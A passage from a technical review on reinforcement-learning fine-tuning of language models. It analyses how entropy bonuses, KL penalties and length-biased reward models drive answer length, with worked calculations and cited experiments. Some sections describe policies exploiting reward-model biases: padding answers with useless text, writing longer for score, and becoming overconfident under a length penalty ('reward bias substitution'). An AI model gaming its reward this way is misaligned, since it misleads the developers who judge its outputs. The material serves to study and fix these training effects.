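A toy reference model shows how small α can be. At every position, it stops with probability 0.01 or writes one of three content tokens, each with probability 0.33. Every answer gets the same score.

An answer with L content tokens has a reference probability of 0.01 × 0.33^L, and there are 3^L such answers. Under the best policy, the total weight on length L is therefore proportional to

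(3 × 0.33^(β/(α+β)))^L.

If the number in the outer brackets is below 1, the weights shrink with length and the average length is finite; otherwise, the average length is infinite.

| α as a share of β | Average length under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 0.2% | 127 |
| 0.5% | 220 |
| 0.8% | about 800 |
| 0.9% | about 6,200 |
| 1% | no finite limit |

For a policy that never stops, the entropy bonus outweighs the KL penalty once α exceeds about 0.9 per cent of β. Such a policy gives each content token a probability of 1/3 instead of 0.33, so its KL is log(1/0.99), or 0.01005 nats, at every token. Its entropy is log 3, or 1.099 nats. The threshold is therefore the point where 1.099·α equals 0.01005·β. At β = 0.05, α must be above roughly 0.00046.

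For ordinary text, the threshold for α/β would be roughly the reference model's chance of stopping at a given token divided by its entropy per token. With an average length of 500 tokens and an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, the threshold is about 0.7 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real models stop mostly when an answer is complete. If the reference model would stop at some point with probability 0.99, continuing there adds 4.6 nats to the KL term at once, which lowers the reward by 0.23 at β = 0.05.

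A small drop in the score per token also restores a finite length. In the toy model with α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, a drop of 0.0006 per token is enough. The model and its threshold apply only to the entropy reward, not to the loss term that most developers use.

### The entropy loss term

The entropy loss term contributes the gradient of H(s) at the positions the policy has already reached. Like a KL loss term, it keeps only the path-wise part of the gradient. The return-to-go doesn't include the entropy of later tokens, so the policy gets no entropy reward for choosing to continue.

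An entropy bonus acts on the end token as it does on every other token. If a token has probability p, raising the entropy H moves its logit by an amount proportional to p·(−log p − H), so the logit rises if p is below e^(−H) and falls if p is above it. The bonus therefore makes stopping more likely in the middle of an answer, where the end token is improbable, but less likely at the natural end, where stopping is the most likely choice.

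The next table shows one fairly large update, a step of size 1 on the logits. In the middle of the answer, two other tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.199. At the natural end, the only alternative has a probability of 0.05.

| Position | End token before | End token after |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the answer | 0.001 | 0.00114 |
| Natural end | 0.95 | 0.935 |

Over 300 positions like the first, the chance of stopping early rises from 25.9 to 28.9 per cent. At the natural end, the chance of continuing rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent. The first increase is larger here, but if the mid-answer stopping probability were 0.0001, the chance of stopping early would rise only from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent. The net effect depends on these probabilities and on how much the policy writes after it misses the natural end. A real network also shares parameters between positions, which makes the direction of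 the net effect even harder to predict.

The effect on length is clearer at very large weights. If the loss term drives the policy all the way to uniform choices, the end token is one of more than a hundred thousand equally likely tokens, so the policy rarely samples it and almost every answer runs to the length limit. This happens even though the policy gets no reward for length.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy degraded towards uniform choices at an entropy weight of 0.05, and attributes this to the size of the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-7B, on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million, and the logarithm in the entropy gradient is largest for the rest.

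The change can also be sudden because, under the logit formula, the push on rare tokens grows as they gain probability. If 150,000 rare tokens share a total probability of 0.01 per cent, the combined push on their logits is about 0.002. At 1 per cent, it is about 0.16. Hu and colleagues also argue that the pressure builds up with the length of the answer, because the bonus applies at every token. This pushes the policy to be random at more positions, but doesn't reward it for adding them.

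Developers have found the entropy bonus hard to control. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, entropy fell during training on mathematics despite the bonus, but rose far too much when the same coefficient was used on mathematics and code together. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a policy whose text became largely meaningless under strong entropy regularisation, with high entropy at nearly every token. It suggests that one uncertain token makes the next more uncertain, so a longer answer has more places where uncertainty can start to build up. *TRE* (2026) varied the maximum answer length and found that a mild entropy bonus helped at short limits and did harm at long ones.

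### Entropy and length in the same models

The simplest evidence linking entropy to length is a correlation in *PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025), which compared reasoning models from several families on four sets of mathematics problems. Models with higher average entropy per token wrote longer answers. The models' reasoning had much higher entropy than the final answers that followed.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Exploration* that entropy in Qwen2.5-7B's answers was higher at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its own work. A model that checks itself often would therefore write longer answers and have higher average entropy, without either causing the other.

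Answer length and entropy can also fall together during training. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find longest increasing subsequences, the longest rising sequences that can be picked from a list of numbers without reordering it. When only the final answer earned a reward, length and entropy dropped quickly. Adding a reward for the right format kept length near the original model's and entropy higher, although accuracy ended up about the same. Since the experimenters changed the format reward and not entropy itself, the result doesn't show that low entropy shortens answers.

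### Experiments that penalised entropy

Huang and colleagues then changed entropy deliberately. Their method takes the average entropy of the reasoning, subtracts the average entropy of the final answer, and deducts any positive difference from the reward for a correct answer. Wrong answers get a fixed low score. They trained on school-level word problems and measured the average length on the four test sets.

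| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,853 | 4,341 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,614 | 7,596 | 3,498 |

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 64.4 to 64.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 81.1 to 80.5 per cent for the larger. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is good evidence that penalising entropy can shorten answers, but not that it does so by penalising each extra token. The method uses average entropy, so extra reasoning with the same entropy as the rest doesn't increase the penalty. The answers must have become shorter because the less random ones were also shorter, perhaps because they contained less checking and fewer fresh starts.

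Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and rewarded it only for confidence, not correctness. They measured confidence in four ways, including low entropy averaged over the answer's tokens. Under all four rewards, average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. A run with ordinary correctness rewards stayed at about 5,300.

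The confidence rewards helped at first. The low-entropy version solved 16.6 per cent of the test problems at step 30, compared with 15.4 per cent for the correctness run at step 100. Its accuracy then stalled or fell, and repetition increased under all four rewards. As in the distillation runs in *MiniLLM*, the model had no task score to lose by writing less. An entropy penalty would probably shorten answers less if correct answers still earned a reward, as they did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

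### Experiments that rewarded entropy

*GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two methods that give correct answers a bonus for high entropy and penalise wrong answers more heavily when the policy was confident. The first sets the bonus token by token, and the second uses the average entropy of the whole answer. Compared with DAPO, the training method they build on, both raised entropy after an initial dip, and answers grew longer. About 10 per cent of answers reached the 4,096-token limit, clearly more than under DAPO.

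Neither method adds up entropy over the answer. In the token-level version, each token's bonus depends on how its entropy compares with that of other correct answers at the same position, and the bonus for later tokens doesn't count towards earlier ones. The growth in length therefore doesn't come from reward accumulating with each step, as it did for the robot that kept doing the splits. Tan and colleagues say the entropy bonus encourages exploration, which leads to longer answers. In their experiment, the new rewards changed both entropy and length, but the penalty for confident mistakes changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show that higher entropy made the answers longer.

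The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the best reason to doubt a simple link between entropy bonuses and longer answers. They compared an entropy loss term with a third way of using entropy, which adds α times the entropy at each position to the advantage of the token sampled there. This method treats the added term as a constant when computing gradients and caps it at half the size of the original advantage.

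Unlike an entropy reward, this entropy advantage leaves out later tokens. It is also the same whichever token the policy drew, unless the cap applies, so by the baseline argument its average effect should be close to zero. The remaining effect comes from the cap, sampling noise and any reuse of old answers for several updates. There is no mathematical reason to expect this advantage to make answers longer.

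Under ordinary GRPO, answer length grew for about 1,000 steps and then fell slightly. With the entropy advantage, it kept growing and passed the baseline, while the repetition rate stayed about the same as the baseline's. Yet at step 2,000 this run's entropy was 0.17, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. In the run with the loss term, entropy rose sharply after step 1,500, but answers didn't become as long as with the entropy advantage. Cheng and colleagues explain that their method strengthens uncertain choices, such as a decision to check a result, so the policy makes them more often and with more confidence.

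In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compared the loss term with the entropy advantage, this time with a length penalty. They applied the entropy advantage only to problems that were hard for the model, and made the loss term five times stronger on those problems. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model and use of entropy | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
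|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 3,701 | 10,382 | 10,958 |
| 7B, loss term | 2,170 | 6,824 | 7,311 |
| 7B, entropy advantage | 2,327 | 7,543 | 8,327 |
| 1.5B, before training | 4,772 | 12,164 | 11,981 |
| 1.5B, loss term | 3,067 | 8,511 | 8,390 |
| 1.5B, entropy advantage | 2,497 | 7,713 | 7,350 |

Luo, Liu and colleagues attribute the 7-billion-parameter model's longer answers partly to the entropy advantage, which they say inherently tends to lengthen text. With their smaller model, the order of answer lengths is reversed on all three tests, so the tendency can't be very general. The length penalty made all the trained models write less than before, so the table can't show what either use of entropy would do alone.

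### Experiments that changed length

Length can also affect entropy. In *DeepCompress*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a bonus for answers longer than others to the same problem, and another with a matching penalty. They used no KL penalty. The length bonus raised the policy's entropy during training, while the length penalty kept it low and stable.

On a set of hard problems, the model with the bonus averaged 13,575 tokens and solved 11.9 per cent, while the model with the penalty averaged 2,520 tokens and solved 9.9 per cent. Neither reward included an entropy term, so entropy and length could be correlated in other training runs simply because some other part of the reward favours long answers.

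Liang and colleagues' main method rewards short answers to easy problems and long answers to hard ones. Entropy rose at first and then levelled off. On the hard problems, the model averaged 5,942 tokens and solved 13.8 per cent, while an earlier model trained without the length reward averaged 7,180 tokens and solved 11.4 per cent.

Luo, Liu and colleagues likewise found that a stronger length penalty lowered entropy, both with the loss term and with the entropy advantage. But *DLER* (2025) suggests that a lasting fall can be avoided. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to fit its answers into 4,000 tokens and relaxed the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Many of the tokens that the usual limit held back were improbable ones at uncertain points in the reasoning. With the higher limit, entropy dropped at first and then rose again, even though training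 still favoured short answers.

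## Can the KL penalty hold back a reward model that prefers long answers?

The KL penalty can somewhat limit the effect of a reward model's preference for long answers, but usually not enough at the values of β that developers use. A policy can write much longer answers while drifting only slightly from the reference model, so even a weak preference for length can outweigh the penalty. In the best-known experiment, tripling β almost halved the length of answers in one of three tasks and hardly changed it in the other two.

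### Where the preference for length comes from

Reward models learn from comparisons of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A lead of 1 point therefore means odds of 2.72 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

If better answers tend to be longer, a reward model can use length to predict which answers annotators prefer. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder. Longer answers can contain more of the content people want, but annotators may also favour long answers for their own sake. A reward model that relies on length can therefore do well on test data from the same source but misjudge the answers a policy writes later.

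Preference data often favours longer answers only slightly. In Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer was preferred 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of the time in three other datasets. Yet when its reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

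Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause of this amplification by tracking the reward models over several passes through the data. The predicted difference in score stayed near zero for most pairs. The strong predictions, including many wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Balancing the data by length brought the correlation close to zero in two datasets, but in the third it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy dropped in all three.

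### How researchers measure the bias

A correlation between score and length doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore kept correctness fixed. For each school-level maths problem in a set, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. The two correct versions averaged 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank each correct version above the wrong answer equally often.

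An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020, chose the correct answer more often when that answer was wordy. When the correct answer was of normal length, the model did no better than chance. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

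The result also depends on which answers one compares. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, was among those that overcorrected on the maths problems. On RewardBench2, a test with many kinds of prompt, its scores still rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, some of which need longer answers.

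Reinforcement learning favours some answers to a prompt over other answers to the same prompt, so the correlation between reward and length within prompts matters more than the pooled correlation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the within-prompt correlation with 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions and found 0.13 for the Skywork model and 0.17 for the DeBERTa model. They also tested an earlier correction for length bias. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

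These correlations are far weaker than the ones from 2023, although the prompts and answers also differ. But a correlation doesn't show how much reward an extra token adds, and even a small amount may outweigh the KL penalty if longer answers add little KL divergence.

### How little drift a longer answer needs

Take again a reference model that stops with probability 1/100 at each token, so that its answers average 100 tokens, counting the end token. Suppose the policy stops with probability 1/200 and otherwise chooses its words exactly as the reference model does. Its answers average 200 tokens. The KL divergence in each state is

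(1/200)·log[(1/200)/(1/100)] + (199/200)·log[(199/200)/(99/100)] = 0.00155 nats.

Over 200 tokens this adds up to 0.31 nats. With β = 0.04, doubling the mean length therefore incurs a penalty of 0.012 points of reward for the whole answer. No policy can double the mean length with a smaller penalty, because the KL divergence for a given mean is smallest when each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its length. Here that produces another constant stopping probability.

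| Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 2.41 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 6.74 | 0.270 |

Each token added to the mean length increases the KL divergence slightly more than the one before, but never by more than 0.01 nats, the KL divergence per token of a policy that never stops. If every token raises the score by s points, the best policy therefore has a finite mean answer length only if s is less than about 0.01·β. At β = 0.04, the limit is 0.0004 points per token, or 0.04 points per hundred tokens.

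Length increases the KL penalty more in real models because their answers have natural ends. Writing past a point where the reference model would stop with probability 0.99 adds 4.6 nats, as in the previous section, which subtracts 0.18 points from the reward at β = 0.04. But once the policy has begun another paragraph, the reference model also gives a high probability to finishing it, so the next tokens may add little to the penalty until the text reaches another natural end.

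### What happened when researchers tripled β

Singhal and colleagues trained versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used three tasks, called WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. WebGPT has questions that need long answers, with human preferences. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences based on user votes. RLCD has conversations, with preferences that a language model helped to generate. The team usually set β to 0.04. They also tried 0.12, but went no higher because training failed to converge at larger values.

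| Task | Mean length before training | After training, β = 0.04 | After training, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

On WebGPT, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 removed most of the growth in length, but it also reduced the gain in score from 0.70 points to 0.39. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the answers from the β = 0.12 run only 45 per cent of the time, though such judges may favour longer answers.

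The Stack result is weak evidence about the penalty, because the software cut test answers at 256 tokens and both runs were already close to that limit. RLCD answers were far below the limit, so the larger β did fail to shorten them.

A length limit during training also complicates the WebGPT result. The software cut off training answers at 156 tokens, but at β = 0.04 the test answers averaged 230. During training, the reward model never scored text past token 156, and the KL penalty never applied to it. Some of the added length may therefore come from a policy that learned not to stop before the cutoff and was never trained to stop after it.

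Changing the reward model had a larger effect than changing β. When Singhal and colleagues trained a new reward model on Stack preference data balanced by length, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning. The simulated judges preferred them to the standard run's answers 57 per cent of the time. The team also trained a harmlessness reward model, which gave longer answers slightly lower scores. PPO with that reward model didn't lengthen answers once training had converged. Both results suggest that the reward model, not PPO or the KL term, was the main cause of the growth in length.

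### The break-even drift

An extra token that raises the score by s points and adds d nats of drift raises the return when s is greater than β·d, so the break-even drift is s/β. In the WebGPT run with β = 0.04, the mean score rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while the mean length rose by 130 tokens. That is roughly 0.0054 points per token, which gives a break-even drift of about 0.135 nats per token. At the 0.02 nats per token used in earlier examples, the penalty is 0.0008 points per token, about a seventh of the gain.

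The same calculation for the other tasks suggests why tripling β worked on WebGPT but not on RLCD.

| Task | Score gained per extra token | Break-even drift, β = 0.04 | Break-even drift, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.0054 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Stack | 0.0128 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| RLCD | 0.0314 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

With the larger penalty, extra tokens would have lowered the total reward only if the policy had drifted by more than 0.26 nats at each of them on RLCD, or 0.045 nats on WebGPT. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that constant.

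We can't read these slopes as the effect of length alone, because training also changed the content of the answers. An answer padded with empty sentences might gain nothing. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate length from content by grouping answers into 20-token bands of length and comparing scores before and after training within each band. Only 2 per cent of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. If we count only the part of the gain associated with length, the break-even drift at β = 0.04 falls to 0.57 nats for RLCD and 0.15 for Stack. The RLCD figure is still about four times the one for WebGPT.

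The slope also varies between runs. In the WebGPT run with β = 0.12, the score rose by 0.39 points with 20 extra tokens, or 0.0195 per token, more than three times the slope at β = 0.04. The break-even figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and testing them would require the drift on the extra tokens, which Singhal and colleagues did not report.

Natural ends could explain why the WebGPT answers shortened so sharply. If the reference model would stop at an end with probability 0.99, continuing past it incurs a KL penalty. At a reward slope of 0.0054 per token, making up for that penalty takes 34 more tokens if β is 0.04 and 102 if β is 0.12. If such ends came every 50 tokens, continuing to the next one would raise the total reward at the smaller β and lower it at the larger one. Nobody measured the stopping probabilities in these runs, so this is a guess.

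A small β greatly amplifies a mild preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.70 points means that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer about 67 per cent of the time, or at odds of about 2 to 1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by exp(0.70/β). This factor is about 40 million at β = 0.04 and about 340 at β = 0.12. It equals the person's 2-to-1 odds only at β = 1.

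### Policies rewarded only for length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything but length:

score = 1 − |T/L − 1|,

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target. The score rises until the answer reaches the target and then falls, so the policy has no reason to write without limit. Below the target, each token adds exactly 1/L points, for example 0.0064 on WebGPT. Here the slope is causal, because nothing else affects the score.

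The next table gives mean lengths with and without a KL penalty. The percentages in brackets show how often the simulated judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the initial model's.

| Task | Before training | Target | β = 0.04 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 (56%) | 167 (53%) |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 (59%) | 248 (58%) |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 (64%) | 163 (51%) |

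On WebGPT and RLCD, the KL penalty kept answers well below the target length, but without it they overshot. These results are better evidence that the penalty can restrain length than the runs with a learned reward model, where the value of an extra token was uncertain. Stack answers were again close to the test limit.

The effect on WebGPT is larger than a constant stopping probability would predict. Under that assumption, 21 per cent of the reference model's answers reach 156 tokens. Making every answer reach that length adds log(1/0.21), or 1.56 nats, of KL. At β = 0.04 this is a penalty of 0.06 points, while the score rises by about half a point. Yet the real policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. The penalty was probably larger in practice because it also applied to continuing past an answer's natural end and to drift that brought no reward.

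The KL penalty also seems to have affected what the policy added to its answers. On RLCD, the policy with the penalty won 64 per cent of comparisons with the initial model, while the one without it wrote longer answers and won 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, which would have a high KL divergence. That is plausible for the start of a repetition but less so for the rest, because in the distillation runs described earlier, both models assigned high probability to repeated text once it had begun.

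With the KL penalty, rewarding length alone worked about as well, as far as these judges could detect, as using the learned reward models, which won 58, 58 and 63 per cent of comparisons on the three tasks.

### Length growth with a very small β

More recent training runs often use a far smaller β. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a new method, GR3, on two Qwen3 chat models trained with the Skywork reward model. GR3 multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the group's average.

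The table gives results on two sets of chat prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and a language model judges the answers. Only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
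| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled the length of answers. For the smaller model, the uncorrected score rose by 19 points while the length-corrected score fell by 6, so the extra length probably added little of value. GR3 reached equal or better scores with answers close to their original length, which shows that the models didn't need much longer answers to improve.

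The KL penalty in these chat runs was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The KL term was also in the loss, where it doesn't penalise the choice to keep writing for the drift on later tokens. Even if it had been in the reward, a drift of 0.02 nats on each of the 1,172 tokens that the larger model added would have lowered the reward by only 0.023, on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 1. The doubling in length is therefore no evidence that a strong KL penalty would have failed.

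Measuring a reward model's bias can reveal little about the outcome of training. The Skywork reward model had penalised wordy answers to maths problems, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length within prompts. Training may have produced long answers of a kind that the measurements didn't include, or the reward model may have rewarded added content, such as extra examples and detail, which takes up space.

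Li, Lou and colleagues also trained reasoning models on mathematics without a KL penalty, using a program to check the answers. Ordinary GRPO shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME 2024 problems from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens but lengthened its answers to MATH500 problems from 3,994 to 5,006. Removing the KL penalty doesn't lengthen answers on every set of problems if the score doesn't reward length.

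### When another bias replaces length

Lamparth and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model with β = 0.02, twenty times the value in the chat runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, and average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. The larger β may have helped, but we can't separate its effect from that of the software's 256-token limit on training answers, or from the differences in policy model and prompts between the two studies.

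Further runs deducted 0.04 or 0.08 points for every token. A KL penalty in the reward with β = 0.02 would match the larger deduction only if the drift were 4 nats at every token. The next table shows averages over four runs for each trained setting. TriviaQA has factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
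|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and was wrong more often on open questions. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction removes the reward for one unwanted feature, training can reinforce another that the reward model also scores highly.

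Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty encourages the policy to drop expressions of doubt because they take up words. Reward models tend to favour confident wording anyway. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models picked the correct answer 22.6 per cent less often, on average, when it began with an admission of uncertainty. But Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the Skywork model's preference for confidence had caused the change. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

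All of these runs used the same KL coefficient, so a penalty of this strength did not prevent the substitution. In principle, a stronger penalty should restrain both biases, because it applies to drift in any direction, not only in length. It would also restrain useful changes, as the smaller gain in score on WebGPT at β = 0.12 suggests.

### The same sum in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers. It treats β times an answer's summed log-ratio as the answer's score, and lowers the loss

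−log σ(β·[sum of log-ratios of the preferred answer − sum of log-ratios of the rejected answer]),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The sum is the same as in the KL penalty, but in DPO a longer answer has more tokens over which the policy can build up a score. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, a 200-token answer scores 2β and a 50-token answer scores 0.5β. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) links DPO's reliance on length to this sum. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and its correction shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent.

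DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so summing over tokens creates no preference for length at that optimum. The length bias must come from the preference data or from training that stops short of the optimum. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did on all three tasks. DPO's answers averaged 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

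Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogues and on summaries, and its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the preference data. Length increased as β fell from 0.5 to 0.05, but the KL divergence from the reference model correlated only weakly with length, so limiting drift may not be enough to limit length. After they added a length term to the loss, models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, even though they had drifted further. GPT-4 also judged their answers better, with win rates close to 20 per cent higher on dialogues and close to 15 per cent higher on summaries.

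## How can the length incentive be measured and removed?

Developers can detect a length incentive by logging the KL penalty per token and per answer, checking how it grows with length, and repeating the run with the KL term removed or moved. A change in length alone doesn't show that the KL term caused it, because the way GRPO averages its loss and the way PPO estimates advantages can also lengthen or shorten answers. The common remedies all have side effects. For example, dividing the KL sum by the number of tokens lets the policy lower its penalty by padding its answers.

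### What to log during training

An answer's summed log-ratio is its number of tokens times its average log-ratio per token, so the total can fall because the answer is shorter or because the average is lower. For example, a drop from 8 nats to 4 could mean that the policy has learned to stop sooner, writing 200 tokens instead of 400 at the same 0.02 nats per token. It could also mean that the policy still writes 400 tokens but has moved back towards the reference model, averaging 0.01 nats per token.

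The per-token average is also misleading by itself. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two answers with the same average log-ratio can have exponentially different total ratios. Its log-ratios compare the policy with the older policy that wrote the training answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a comparison with the reference model. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer is 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and a 1,000-token answer is about 485 million times as probable.

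The slope of KL against length is the number of nats each extra token adds. Multiplying it by β gives the penalty per token in points of reward. The comparison should use answers to the same prompt with the same score, because length and correctness are related. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that one small reasoning model's wrong answers on MATH500 averaged 11,519 tokens and its right answers 3,518, though harder problems probably account for much of that gap. If one correct answer to a prompt has 200 tokens and a KL of 3 nats, and another has 600 tokens and a KL of 11 nats, the slope is 0.02 nats per token. At β = 0.05, the longer answer loses 0.4 points more.

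At the optimum under a KL penalty, this slope is zero, because an answer's total log-ratio depends only on its score. A positive slope is therefore a sign of useless drift. A slope of zero doesn't rule out drift, because the policy may already have responded to the incentive by producing fewer long answers. In the earlier two-branch example, 2 nats of useless drift reduce the long branch's share from 50 to 12 per cent. The log-ratio for choosing that branch is then log(0.12/0.5), or −1.43, which brings a long answer's total down to 0.57 nats, the same as a short answer's. The slope is most informative early in training, before answer lengths have changed much.

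The probability of the end token at each position shows where in the answer a change in length arises. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of quantity a hazard, the probability that a text ends at a position if it has not ended before. Changes in the hazard that are too small to notice at any one position can add up to a large effect. For example, if the probability of stopping rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 at each of 1,000 positions in the middle of an answer, the share of answers that stop within those positions rises from 10 to 39 per cent.

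Yang and colleagues measured the probability of stopping only at the last position of each answer. Their average includes answers cut off at the length limit, where this probability is normally low, so part of the decline they found may reflect the growing number of such answers. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring the same set of finished answers throughout training. If a model has several end tokens, the useful measure is their total probability, which Yang and colleagues also recorded.

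The share of truncated answers should be logged separately because the mean length can hide it. If 80 per cent of answers have 1,000 tokens and the rest hit a limit of 8,000, the mean is 2,400, though no answer is that long. A rising share can also point to a fault in the grader. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes a run in which length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The extra length was useless text after the answer, and a stricter format that required the end token after the final closing tag prevented it.

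The same report tracked length on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Answers to these questions also kept getting longer, and better accuracy can't explain that.

### Runs with the KL term removed or moved

Logs can suggest a cause, but testing it requires a second run. The simplest comparison is a run with β set to zero, but this also lets the policy drift further, which may change length through the reward model's biases.

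Moving the KL term from the reward to the loss is a more precise test. On average, a run with k1 in the reward and a run with k2 in the loss, at the same β, differ only in whether each token is also penalized for drift in later tokens. Using k3 in the loss would also change which divergence the training reduces. Under GRPO, developers would need to subtract the KL sum after dividing by the standard deviation, as Yao and colleagues do, and average over tokens in the same way in both runs.

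An experiment by Fatemi and colleagues shows why such a comparison matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. All scores in a group were equal, so the advantages were zero and only the KL term was left. The model's responses soon fell below 80 tokens, which they say was "likely because shorter responses incur lower KL penalties".

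That explanation is doubtful if they used GRPO's standard KL loss, which doesn't penalise a choice for the drift that follows it. They write that the model converged to these short outputs, but the caption of their graph mentions only the minimum length. A run on the same problems with β = 0 would show whether the KL term contributed.

### When averaging the loss changes length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so a token's weight is its answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. At the token where they diverge, the choice that led to the short answer has a weight of −0.01 and the other −0.001. Training therefore penalises the choice that led to the short answer ten times as strongly. Between two correct answers, it favours the short one by the same factor.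 Dr. GRPO removes this division by length.

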